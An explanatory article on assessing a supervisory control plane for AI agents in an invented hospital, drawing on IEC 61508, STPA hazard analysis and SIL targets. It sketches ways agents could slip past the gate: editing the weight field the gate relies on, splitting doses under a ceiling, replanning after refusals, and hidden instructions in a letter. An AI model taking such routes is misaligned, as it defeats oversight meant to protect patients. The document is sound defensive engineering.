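# Assessing an AI supervisory control plane as a safety-critical system: the claim and the evidence it needs

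## What a supervisory control plane is, and what "safety-critical" means

A supervisory control plane is a layer of software and people outside an organisation's AI agents. It authorises, monitors and records what the agents do, and can stop them. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. Some of those tools can move money, change a production database or order a drug for a patient. Where a wrong action can hurt someone, the organisation needs grounds for believing that the control plane will catch it. Engineers of flight controls and reactor protection have a demanding method for justifying such a belief, and calling a control plane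 adequate in their sense is a much stronger claim than calling it useful or well built.

### Where the term comes from

"Control plane" is a networking term. In *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, a terminology document for internet researchers, Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015) define the control plane as the part of a network that decides how devices forward packets and sends those decisions to the devices. The forwarding plane, also called the data plane, follows those instructions to forward, drop or change each packet. A separate management plane monitors and configures the devices. *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, from the market-research firm Forrester, applies the term to AI, where an agent control plane inventories, governs, orchestrates and assures agents from many vendors. Forrester also argues that oversight must sit outside the agent's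 own execution loop so that it stays available when the agent behaves unpredictably.

The term covers more here than it does in networking, where the control plane only supplies the rules and a component of the data plane drops the packet. A supervisory control plane for AI agents also includes the component that sits in the path of each action and can block it. A claim about such a control plane therefore has to cover both the rules and their enforcement.

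"Supervisory control" is an older term from the study of people working with machines. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, use it for people who set a computer's initial conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop. They compare this to managing staff, where the supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The supervisor repeatedly cycles through five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn. A simple example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. A more complex one is a nuclear plant, where electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in extreme conditions and people handle the follow-up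 and the milder faults.

Sheridan and Hennessy had already warned that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with the information available. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents and found that the five steps no longer quite fitted. Their version has seven, with waiting and reviewing as separate stages. In online discussions, they also found developers handing part of the supervision to other agents. A study of 19 developers cannot show how well supervision works in a hospital, but it does show that a supervisor may now see finished work where an earlier operator would have watched the process.

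### The parts, and one order passing through them

As an example, an invented hospital group uses AI agents to place and change medication orders. The agents read patients' records and propose orders, but they cannot write directly to the pharmacy system. Every order passes through the control plane, and a doctor approves those the hospital has classed as high-risk. All the numbers about this hospital are illustrative.

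Suppose an agent reads a new blood result and proposes raising a patient's dose of a blood thinner from 60 mg to 80 mg, twice a day. The proposal goes to the gateway. IBM's *Agent gateway* (Hayes and Downie, 2026) describes a gateway as a single control point between agents and the resources they need, which routes requests, manages permissions and logs activity. Each agent has its own identity and credentials, so the gateway can establish which agent is making the request and on whose authority.

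The gate comes next. It is the deterministic part of the control plane, and it allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules. In this example, it checks whether the agent may change orders on this ward, whether the drug is on its list, and whether the dose is within the ceiling of 1 mg per kilogram of body weight. The record gives the patient's weight as 80 kg, so the proposal passes. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) presents a minimal gate of this kind, which outputs 1 (admit) or 0 (refuse) and requires a proposal to pass four checks. A formal model of the process determines which actions the current state permits, regardless of how the proposal is worded. This is useful because the language model may have read text that an attacker planted.

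In that design, a refusal goes back to the language model as an error and the model plans again, so one bad plan can lead to several requests for the gate to check. The hospital's agents work the same way. If the agent had requested 120 mg, the gate would have refused, and the agent might then have requested 100 mg.

A learned monitor runs alongside the gate. It is a machine-learning model that judges whether an action or series of actions is harmful, and it can be wrong. It might detect that the blood result belongs to the patient in the next bed, an error the gate's rules don't cover. A deployment can have several such models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists a classifier that may block individual actions, a second filter that passes suspicious cases to human auditors, and a highly capable model that reads old records of agents' work offline.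 It also distinguishes a mechanism that examines each attempted action from a sandbox, which limits what the agent can do, whatever it attempts. The hospital's agents have no pharmacy password, which partly serves as a sandbox.

Blood thinners are on the high-risk list, so the gate holds the order until a doctor approves it. The control plane then issues a credential that is valid only for this order and expires within minutes, and the pharmacy system accepts the change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces a single action through a similar sequence. Besides approving or refusing an action, its control layer can narrow the agent's permissions, rewrite the details of a request, or set a checkpoint before the action takes effect so that operators can roll it back. Each part records what it did. The hospital's log likewise holds the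 proposal, every verdict on it and the doctor's name. The last part of the control plane is the stop switch, which lets the duty pharmacist halt one agent or all of them.

In practice, the boundary between the agent and the control plane is less clear. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that gives it tools and memory. They note that the harness may contain approval checkpoints. Such a checkpoint belongs to the control plane only if the agent can neither alter nor bypass it.

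### Safety functions and demands

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software. IEC (2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. *What Is Functional Safety?*, a reproduction of IEC guidance by the automation manufacturer Omron, illustrates the difference with an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the windings overheat is an example of functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not, although it may protect against the same hazard.

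A safety function is a specific thing the control plane must do to prevent a specific harm. In the hospital, for example, it must block any order above the dose ceiling for that drug and that patient. IEC (2005) attaches two requirements to a safety function: what it must do, and how likely it must be to do it when needed. IEC 61508 grades the second requirement on a four-step scale of safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each occasion when the function is needed is called a demand. Here, a demand occurs when an agent proposes a harmful action. A gate that has received only harmless orders has had no demands, so even a thousand correct approvals are almost no evidence that it would block a harmful order.

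Omron's *What Is A Safety-Related System In The Context Of IEC 61508?* defines such a system as all the hardware, software and human elements needed for a safety function whose failure would significantly raise the risk to people or the environment. The approving doctor is therefore part of the system. A dashboard that shows what the agents cost each ward may be important to the finance director, but it is not part of the system because its failure hurts nobody. The *IEC61508 Guide* also confines safety to physical injury and damage to health, so a gate that only stops agents from overspending performs no safety function in this sense, however large the sums, though its owners can still use IEC 61508's methods.

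Safety also differs from security, although AI researchers often use "safety" for both. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) keeps the older engineering usage, in which safety concerns harm that the system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. The hospital has to deal with both, because a security problem, such as a referral letter with hidden instructions for the agent, can lead to a safety problem, such as an overdose.

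The gate can also be wrong in two ways: engineers may not have built it to its specification, or the specification itself may be wrong. Verification checks for the first problem, and validation checks for the second. If the patient in the blood thinner example actually weighs 58 kg but somebody typed the wrong figure on admission, the gate would compare the 80 mg dose with the recorded weight and pass an overdose. Verification would find no fault in the gate, because its specification requires that comparison.

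Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, think this second kind of error is the main danger. According to them, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis (automated inspection of the code) and testing. Investigators have traced the failures to requirements validation. Their example is the pair of Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This is an expert summary of an industry that spends a lot of time and money on verification, so a hospital that spends much less should expect failures of both kinds.

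### Control and oversight

A control plane can contain a lot of supervision that does not prevent failures. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control is operational, acts before or during the event, and can prevent a failure. Oversight is either policy and governance or comes after the event, when it can detect or repair a failure or change incentives. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as an alarm that calls a person when it detects an anomaly, but the person then needs some means of control to intervene.

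By this division the gate and the stop switch are control, and a monthly audit of the log is oversight. The learned monitor is control if it can hold an order and oversight if it only writes a report. A pharmacist's review of the night's orders at eight in the morning can be either. If the nurse gave the drug at midnight, the review is oversight. If the first dose is due at nine, the review is control, because it can still keep the drug from the patient. Manheim and Homewood discuss a similar case, a factory line with a human quality inspector. Management can describe the inspector as overseeing the machine or as a control within a larger system. They ask only that management state which it is and how the arrangement achieves its purpose.

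The doctor's approval will often give only the appearance of control. Manheim and Homewood hold that control needs either limits defined in advance or real-time human judgement, and human judgement needs time and understanding. A doctor who approves forty orders between two patients supplies what they call "a veneer of human oversight". *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* states that its guarantee does not cover a person approving something harmful or data leaking through permitted actions. A hospital that counts the doctor as a safeguard needs an argument that the doctor can really refuse.

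### The order of work

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the traditional engineering of critical systems in eight steps. Applied to the hospital, they run as follows.

1. **Environment.** Describe the wards, patients, staff, record systems and pharmacy, and how each of them goes wrong.
2. **System requirements.** State what effect the control plane must have in that environment, without yet saying how.
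3. **Hazard analysis.** Find the circumstances in which environment and requirements together could lead to harm.
4. **Safety requirements.** Set the constraints and the acceptable failure rates, and require defence in depth, for example that no single fault may lead to catastrophe.
5. **Requirements validation.** Establish that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards, including those that the safeguards bring with them. A fire-suppression system in an aircraft can itself fail dangerously. A gate can block a drug that the patient needs.
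6. **System specification.** Describe how the control plane is to work, and send any new hazard back to the earlier steps.
7. **Implementation and verification.** Build it, and establish that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
8. **Assurance case.** Assemble the argument and evidence on which somebody can decide whether the system may go into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby judge steps 3, 5 and 8 to be the most important, the most difficult and the most prone to failure. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a research proposal for obtaining quantitative guarantees from a formal specification, a world model and a verifier. They criticise even this proposal for addressing only steps 1, 4 and 7, though they accept that the other steps may be implicit.

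They also explain why AI fits the process badly. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know where customers will use it, which undermines steps 1 to 5. Nobody understands in enough detail how a learned model works in a given instance, which undermines steps 6 and 7. A control plane fits better on both counts, because the hospital knows its own wards and an engineer can read the gate's rules. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends much the same arrangement, in which engineers place as little trust as possible in the learned components and guard them with simpler ones that they can assure by conventional means. In that paper, "assured" means that there are good reasons to believe that a harmful behaviour will not occur, or will occur very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands.

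The gate might meet that description, but the learned monitor is as opaque as the agents it watches, and the doctor is tired and has other patients. A hospital might want to claim that the gate never passes an order above the ceiling, that the monitor detects an agent working towards harm over several days, and that the control plane keeps patients safe. Perhaps only the first of these claims could be assessed in this way.

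## Drawing the boundary and finding the hazards

The claim that the hospital's gate never passes an order above the dose ceiling depends on more than the gate. It also depends on the ward's scales, the clerk who types in the patient's weight, the pharmacist who maintains the table of ceilings, and agents having no other way to reach the pharmacy system. Before anyone can assess the claim, the hospital has to write down which of these the claim covers and which are assumptions. Then it has to work out how the whole arrangement, including the gate, could hurt a patient.

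### What the claim covers

The usual mistake is to draw the boundary around the equipment, which Bloomfield and Rushby list among the causes of failure in complex systems. They warn that in AI this means looking only at the algorithm and leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. The mistake is easy to make because the team that builds the gate can test it, but other departments run admissions, pharmacy and the night rota. Aviation rules discourage this mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. By the same reasoning, a supplier can show that it developed its gate carefully, but it cannot claim that the gate is already safe for the hospital's wards.

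The *STPA Handbook* by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method, draws the system boundary around whatever the designers and operators can at least partly control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control the release of radioactive material, but not the wind or the location of the nearby city. The hospital can control how staff weigh patients, but not how ill those patients are. A boundary statement for the hospital might look like this.

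| | Inside the claim | Easy to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The ordering agents on every ward, and any agent they can start | A supplier's agent that sends them messages |
| Tools | The pharmacy system and the patient record | The body-weight field, which sets the dose ceiling |
| Routes out | The pharmacy connection, email, ward messaging | A progress note that a nurse follows as an instruction |
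| Staff | Approving doctors, the duty pharmacist, admissions clerks | Engineers with maintenance passwords; a locum who has never used the stop switch |
| Update channels | New versions of the gate and of the agents' models | Dose tables, drug lists and settings |

The body-weight field shows why the right-hand column matters. If an agent can edit the patient record, it can change a weight from 80 kg to 120 kg, which raises the dose ceiling for the blood thinner from 80 mg to 120 mg. The gate then passes a 120 mg order while working as specified.

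People also change how they use a system once they know it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that human factors guidance mostly assumes a trained operator, while real users adapt a system and use it in ways its designers never planned. Ward staff might find that two orders of 60 mg go through where one of 120 mg does not. An agent that replans after each refusal might find the same workaround, so the ceiling has to apply to the total dose over a period as well as to each order.

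The hospital cannot inspect the supplier's agent or switch it off. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share: one organisation governs them all, several organisations follow agreed rules, or the agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The deploying organisation has less direct control at each step. Once the hospital's agents exchange messages with a wholesaler's agent about substitute drugs, the hospital should treat those messages as part of the environment and assume that some will be wrong or hostile.

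### Checking that every route passes the gate

The search for a bypass should start at the tool and work backwards, because an agent's designers will list only the routes they intended. For the pharmacy system, the hospital lists every account, password and key that can change an order, and every person or program that holds one. It configures the network so that the pharmacy system accepts agents' orders only from the control plane. Testers then try to reach the pharmacy system directly from the machines that run the agents, using every credential the agents hold, and every attempt should fail.

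After that, the hospital compares the pharmacy's log with the gate's log every night. Suppose the pharmacy's log shows 5,000 changes, of which 1,000 are logged under staff names and 3,998 match an approval by the gate. The hospital needs to explain the remaining two before the next night. The comparison has to cover the patient, drug and dose as well as the order number, since an agent might otherwise get approval for 80 mg and send 120 mg. The 1,000 changes under staff names need some attention too, because an agent working in a doctor's open browser session will appear in the log as the doctor.

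Each of these checks can miss a bypass. Comparing logs finds one only after something has used it. The list of credentials can reveal an unused bypass, but only on systems the hospital knows it has. Connection tests cover only the routes the testers thought of. None of these checks would find the editable weight, so the hospital also has to check who can edit each piece of data the gate relies on. A sensible rule is that no agent may change the data the gate uses to judge that agent's orders.

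### From losses to causes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the handbook's method for finding hazards, treats an accident as a failure to control a process. Such a failure can happen even when every component works as intended.

The analysis begins with losses, meaning outcomes that nobody will accept. For the hospital, take one loss, L-1: a medication error, or the lack of a medicine, kills or injures a patient. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and each hazard carries a reference to its losses:

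- H-1: the medication system holds an active order that is harmful to the patient [L-1].
- H-2: the medication system has no active order for a drug the patient needs when the dose is due [L-1].

The handbook advises listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" in any of them, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means. "The gate crashes" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list, and analysts who start from component failures tend to miss harm that arises when nothing has broken. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint: the system must not hold a harmful order, and it must hold every order a patient needs. Further constraints can limit the damage, such as requiring staff to find and cancel a harmful order before the nurse gives the drug. The constraints leave out the gate because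 choosing a solution this early can hide better ones.

The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the hospital, a medicines committee sets the rules, engineers load them into the gate, the gate holds or releases the agents' orders, and the pharmacy system acts on what it receives. Doctors and the duty pharmacist also appear in the diagram. Each controller has decision rules and a process model, which is its information about the thing it controls. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a flaw. If the duty pharmacist can halt all the agents but receives no report of doses that fall due during the halt, she cannot see the effects of halting them.

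The analysts then look for contexts in which each command would lead to a hazard. The handbook lists four ways: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last applies only to commands with a duration, which includes the gate's block if it holds an order until a rule or a person releases it.

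| Case | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Constraint on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed block is not given | The gate does not block an 80 mg dose when the patient weighs 58 kg [H-1] | A clerk typed 80 kg on admission, and the gate has no second reading | Block any dose above 1 mg per kg of the patient's actual weight |
| A block is given wrongly | The gate blocks a 60 mg dose that an 80 kg patient needs tonight [H-2] | Someone loaded a dose table with an empty cell, and the gate takes the ceiling as zero | Do not block a needed dose that is within the ceiling |
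| The block comes too late | The gate blocks a 120 mg order after the pharmacy has released the drug [H-1] | The patient record responds slowly, and the pharmacy system accepts any order that has waited 30 seconds | Give the verdict before the pharmacy can act |
| The block is lifted too soon | The gate releases a high-risk order before a doctor has approved it [H-1] | A restart wipes the list of held orders | Keep the hold until a doctor decides, even through a restart |

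The context in each row has to describe what is actually true. It should be "when the patient weighs 58 kg" rather than "when the record wrongly gives 80 kg", because the record error is only one of several possible causes. The gate cannot satisfy the constraint about actual weight by itself, so the hospital has to add a requirement on the ward, such as a second weighing before any high-risk order. If the boundary had been drawn around the gate alone, nobody would have been responsible for this requirement.

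A row stays in the table even if an existing safeguard covers it. The doctor may catch the 80 mg dose, but an analyst using STPA assumes the worst case, in which the doctor doesn't. The same four questions apply to people. The duty pharmacist might fail to press the stop switch, press it while agents are renewing insulin, press it too late, or let the agents resume before anyone has found the fault.

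The handbook calls its four categories provably complete, but that claim covers only the types of unsafe command, not the contexts in which commands are unsafe. If nobody on the team knows that children's doses follow a different rule, working through the four categories will not reveal the missing case.

The last step is to ask what could cause each unsafe action, and what could stop a correct command from taking effect. Wrong information is a common cause. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration produces a false touchdown signal, and the computer switches off the thruster in mid-air. Google Cloud's incident log (2026) describes a British data centre that lost its only working power feed in October 2026 while engineers were repairing the other. The sensors on the feed under repair were on the wrong side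 of an open switch and still measured live voltage, so the controller never started the generators. The standby controller ran the same logic from the same sensors, so it didn't start them either.

Growth can also cause an unsafe action even when no part is faulty. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to Amazon's warehouse robots. In one scenario, a system designed for 20 robots has to serve 50, and its response time rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, which is too slow to stop a robot for a person. The proposed framework has yet to undergo field trials, but a hospital that expands its agents from three wards to thirty should expect to recheck the "too late" row of its table.

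### The control plane as a source of harm

A layer that every action must pass through can stop every action at once. CrowdStrike sells a security program, called a sensor, that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the total. Withdrawing the update did not repair machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. About 99 per cent of the sensors were back online by 29 July. The American Hospital Association reported effects that varied among hospitals across the United States.

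CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template for detection rules that defined 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20. Every test, and the four sets of rules released that spring, had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing input. One of the rules released on 19 July required a value there. The program that validated new rules was written for 21 inputs, so it passed this one. With no check on the length of the input list, the sensor then read past its end and crashed Windows.

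Service Control, the Google component that failed on 12 June 2025, is an even closer match for the kind of control plane assessed here. It checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within policy and quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's full report. On 29 May, Google added a new quota check without proper error handling. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control crashed on the blank fields, restarted and crashed again.

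Google had built an off switch for the new check. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. In the largest regions, the restarting programs all queried the same database at once and overloaded it, so recovery in one region took 2 hours 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) gives Google's preliminary figure of three hours for the whole incident, while Google (2025) lists Gmail, Calendar, Meet and other office products as affected for just over five hours. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had brought down its status page. Some customers lost their monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud.

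Both companies released code carefully. CrowdStrike tested new sensor versions in-house, then with early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Google rolled out its new check region by region. But in each case the change that triggered the failure was to data, which went everywhere at once. Google Cloud records a similar event on 27 February 2026, when a configuration change to the safety filter for all Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour 58 minutes. The hospital's dose table is the same kind of data, so it belongs inside the boundary, and a new version should go to one ward before the others.

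### Why stopping is not safe

Many machines have a safe state, such as an electric motor that will not overheat with the power off. The hospital's medication system has none, because blocking every order prevents H-1 but causes H-2. Suppose the agents place 4,000 orders a day, spread evenly, and one in ten is for something the patient must have on time, such as insulin. A three-hour stop, as long as Google's, would delay about 500 orders, 50 of them urgent.

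After its outage, Google promised to redesign Service Control so that it "fails open", meaning that requests go through when a check breaks down. That is reasonable for a quota check, since the worst result is that a customer uses too much of something. If the hospital's dose check failed open, every overdose an agent proposed during the outage would go through unless it was on the doctor's list. If it failed closed, patients would miss doses. The problem is milder for Negri's robots. His analysis counts a robot that cannot move as a hazard, but the loss he assigns to a needless stop is downtime. He also sets a target that fewer than 2 per cent of the safeguard's interventions create a new hazard.

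The hospital therefore has to choose a fallback for each order. When the gate refuses an increase from 60 mg to 120 mg, the 60 mg order can stay in force and a pharmacist can get an alert. Keeping the earlier order works badly if the agent was trying to cancel the drug because the patient had started to bleed, and it is impossible for a patient admitted an hour ago who has no earlier order. If the whole control plane fails, staff prescribe by hand and a pharmacist checks their work. They need enough people on shift, recent practice, and a way of working that doesn't depend on the failed computers. They also need a plan for the return to service, when hundreds of waiting orders will reach the gate and the approving doctors at the same time.

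### Requirements that nobody validated

Bloomfield and Rushby claim, without giving a reference at that point, that modern aircraft accidents trace to failures in requirements validation. If so, work like this table is especially important. The Boeing 737 MAX fits the pattern, but the CrowdStrike and Google failures do not, because a missing length check and an unhandled blank are ordinary coding errors that verification is meant to catch.

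The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. On any flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 falsely reported a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, much the same sequence killed 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Regulators grounded the fleet that month, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020.

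In STPA's terms, MCAS acted on wrong information and gave a command in a context where that command was dangerous. Boeing had considered unwanted activation but assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced the tail movement but not the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS. During development, Boeing had also increased the maximum tail movement MCAS could command from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and documents it had given the FAA did not reflect the change.

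US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. For the MAX, the FAA delegated much of that work to Boeing, including work on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to judge Boeing's proposals independently. Delegation removed people who might have questioned the single-sensor design, though it did not create that design.

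The hospital's gate also relies on a single sensor reading, the recorded weight, and assumes that a doctor who approves forty orders between two patients will notice a dangerous one. A fair test of that assumption would give the doctor all forty orders, with the usual interruptions, and hide an overdose among them. If the hospital later lets agents start new drugs as well as change doses, the team has to review every row of the table again. If the gate's supplier fills in that table, the hospital needs its own pharmacist and engineer who understand the gate well enough to challenge the supplier's entries.

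## How reliable the control plane has to be

A constraint such as "block any dose above 1 mg per kg" also needs a limit on how often the control plane may fail to enforce it. That limit depends on how much harm the hospital will tolerate and how often its agents propose something harmful. A limit of zero isn't useful, because nobody could show that a layer that includes a learned monitor and a tired doctor never fails.

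### From tolerable harm to a target

Suppose the hospital group has extended its agents from 4,000 orders a day to 50,000 across all its sites, and that 1 order in 10,000 would do serious harm if it went through. That makes 5 demands a day on the control plane, or 1,825 a year. If the group will tolerate one such harm in ten years, the control plane may miss only one of 18,250 demands, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) has to be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ or lower.

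Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, a white paper for the process industries, give the general rule for a single safeguard:

tolerable harm rate ≥ demand rate × pfd

In their example, a valve has to open when pressure builds up in a gas-flaring system, with a mechanical safety device as backup. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the required pfd for the valve function falls from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The hospital has about ninety times as many demands as a plant with 20 a year.

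The target can also be a rate per hour. One harm in ten years is 0.1 a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so the control plane may cause at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ harmful failures an hour. This calculation does not use the demand rate.

IEC 61508 defines the average probability of failure on demand as mean unavailability, roughly the share of time in which a safeguard cannot respond. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that this differs from the share of demands that software gets wrong. A gate that runs all year without a crash but passes one overdose in a hundred has an unavailability of zero and a per-demand failure probability of 0.01. The hospital needs the per-demand figure, which a supplier's uptime figures don't measure.

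### The SIL bands

IEC 61508 has one set of bands for failures per demand and another for failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing company, gives the rule for choosing between them. A function is in low demand mode if it acts only on demand and demands come no more than once a year. If demands come more often than that, it is in high demand mode. A function that keeps equipment safe as part of normal operation is in continuous mode. The last column below converts the hourly limits into misses per demand at the hospital's 1,825 demands a year.

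| SIL | Low demand: pfd | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly limit at 1,825 demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 miss in 21,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 miss in 210,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 miss in 2.1 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 miss in 21 million |

With five demands a day, the hospital is in high demand mode and should use the hourly bands. Its target of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour is slightly too lax for SIL 1, the lowest level. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts a control system in this mode as safety-related if its owner claims a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. A hospital manager could wrongly conclude from this that the control plane is an ordinary piece of IT, when it has to stop 18,249 harmful orders out of 18,250,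 a pfd that would fall in the SIL 4 band if the low-demand column applied.

The label looks modest because the hourly limits stay the same however many demands arrive. According to the chip maker Analog Devices, the two scales agree at about one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. The hospital's demand rate is about 2,000 times that. IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, permits either measure for high-demand functions, and Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it gives no guidance on choosing between them.

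Dividing the control plane's work among several safety functions also changes the SIL, because each function has its own. Suppose the hospital splits the work into five functions, each with a fifth of the demands and a fifth of the tolerable harm. Each function then has an hourly target of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, well inside SIL 1, but the required pfd is still 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Since the SIL also determines how rigorously engineers must develop the function, the hospital should state the pfd and the assumed demand rate next to any SIL it quotes.

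The standard also forbids claiming a pfd below 10⁻⁵, or fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, for a safety function. If the hospital would tolerate only one harm in a hundred years, it would need a pfd of 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, and no single function could provide that.

### Aviation's figure

In aviation, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, quotes this figure from the European standard for large aeroplanes, which uses it as the approximate value of "extremely improbable". The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the limit comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

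The hospital's target allows an hourly failure rate about 11,000 times aviation's 10⁻⁹, but much of the gap arises because aviation's figure covers one failure condition on one aircraft, while the hospital's covers every harmful order across the whole group. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have one accident in a little over three years and still meet the overall objective of 10⁻⁷. Such an accident could kill hundreds of people, whereas a wrong order usually harms one. A supplier who offered the hospital 10⁻⁹ per hour would be promising to miss only one in about 210 million harmful orders, which is far beyond what IEC 61508 allows anyone to claim per demand.

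### Who decides what is tolerable

Engineers cannot derive the figure of one serious harm in ten years. Bloomfield and Rushby call the tolerability of risk a social and political issue that involves asking who bears the risk and who benefits. They report a judgement that being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than dying in an accident caused by a human driver. Patients may feel the same about AI agents, so matching the error rate of the hospital's own doctors might not be enough.

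*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. People tolerate the risks in between for the sake of some benefit, provided they are kept as low as reasonably practicable. HSE puts the lower boundary at an individual risk of death of about one in a million a year. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because public concern usually matters more. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable line, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

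HSE wrote these figures for work activities, so the hospital would be using them outside their original purpose. If the group treats 100,000 patients a year and every serious harm is a death, one death in ten years is a risk of 1 in a million per patient per year, which is at the lower boundary. But if half the risk falls on 1,000 patients with failing kidneys, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 20,000 per year, fifty times the average.

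Meeting the target does not end the hospital's duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a risk must compare it with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may refuse a measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. If a second weighing before each high-risk order would halve the remaining deaths, saving 0.05 lives a year, the benefit is £50,000 a year at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for preventing a death. At £150,000 a year, the second weighing would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The hospital may still have to do it under HSE's test, since a cost of three times the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate. HSE offers no formula for gross disproportion, but it accepts a larger disproportion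 when the initial risk is larger.

HSE's inspectors usually avoid this calculation by asking whether the owner follows recognised good practice. If a new technology has none, HSE expects the owner to follow existing practice where it applies and ask what more could reduce the risk. For the hospital, that means starting with the checks pharmacists already make on doctors' orders. The board should decide on the tolerable rate openly, with patients and clinicians present, before the supplier has said what its gate can achieve.

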